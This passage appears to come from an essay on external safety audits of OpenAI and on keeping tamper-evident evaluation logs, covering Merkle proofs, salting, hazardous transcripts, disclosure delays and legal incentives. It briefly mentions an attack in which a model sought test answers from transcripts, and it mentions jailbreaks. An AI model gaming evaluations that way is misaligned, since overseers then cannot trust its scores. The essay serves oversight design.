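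The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The limits on conversations are a particular weakness, because the people who ran an omitted test may be the only ones who know about it. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a large part of an ordinary auditor's job.

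Early signs from the Apollo pilot are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the scope. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent a definite finding. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold data for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Those are reasonable grounds in principle, but an outsider can't easily tell when a company is using them as an excuse.

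### Reasons to log less

A detailed log could reveal how a developer trains its models. For example, a competitor who saw scores jump at a certain step could guess when the developer introduced a new method. The developer can avoid most of this risk by controlling who reads the log instead of recording less. With a Merkle tree, which combines hashes of the entries in pairs until one hash remains, the developer can show an auditor a single entry and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing the rest. For a log of 1,000 entries, the proof needs about ten extra hashes. Each entry should also contain a long random number, because otherwise someone could discover a score by hashing every value from 0 to 100 and comparing the results with the entry's hash.

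Hazardous content is a stronger reason for restraint. A transcript in which a model breaks into a network or corrects a pathogen protocol may help an attacker, or a model looking for test answers, as in the July attack. The developer could encrypt such transcripts, keep them on a separate system and put only their hashes in the main log. Deleting the most hazardous ones after a fixed period might also be sensible, although nobody could then regrade them.

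Findings sometimes need to stay private for a while too. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce warns developers before it publishes serious security flaws, including universal jailbreaks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. A short delay protects the public while the developer repairs the flaw, but the delay mainly protects the developer if it has no time limit.

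Legal exposure may be the strongest reason for companies to keep fewer records, though they rarely cite it. A log showing an alert on day 65 and no response until day 100 would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes this a practical concern. A developer that tests less often has fewer ignored alerts to explain, so punishing bad scores without requiring tests could discourage testing. A legal duty to keep the log would remove that advantage, particularly if regulators treated a missing entry more severely than a false alarm.
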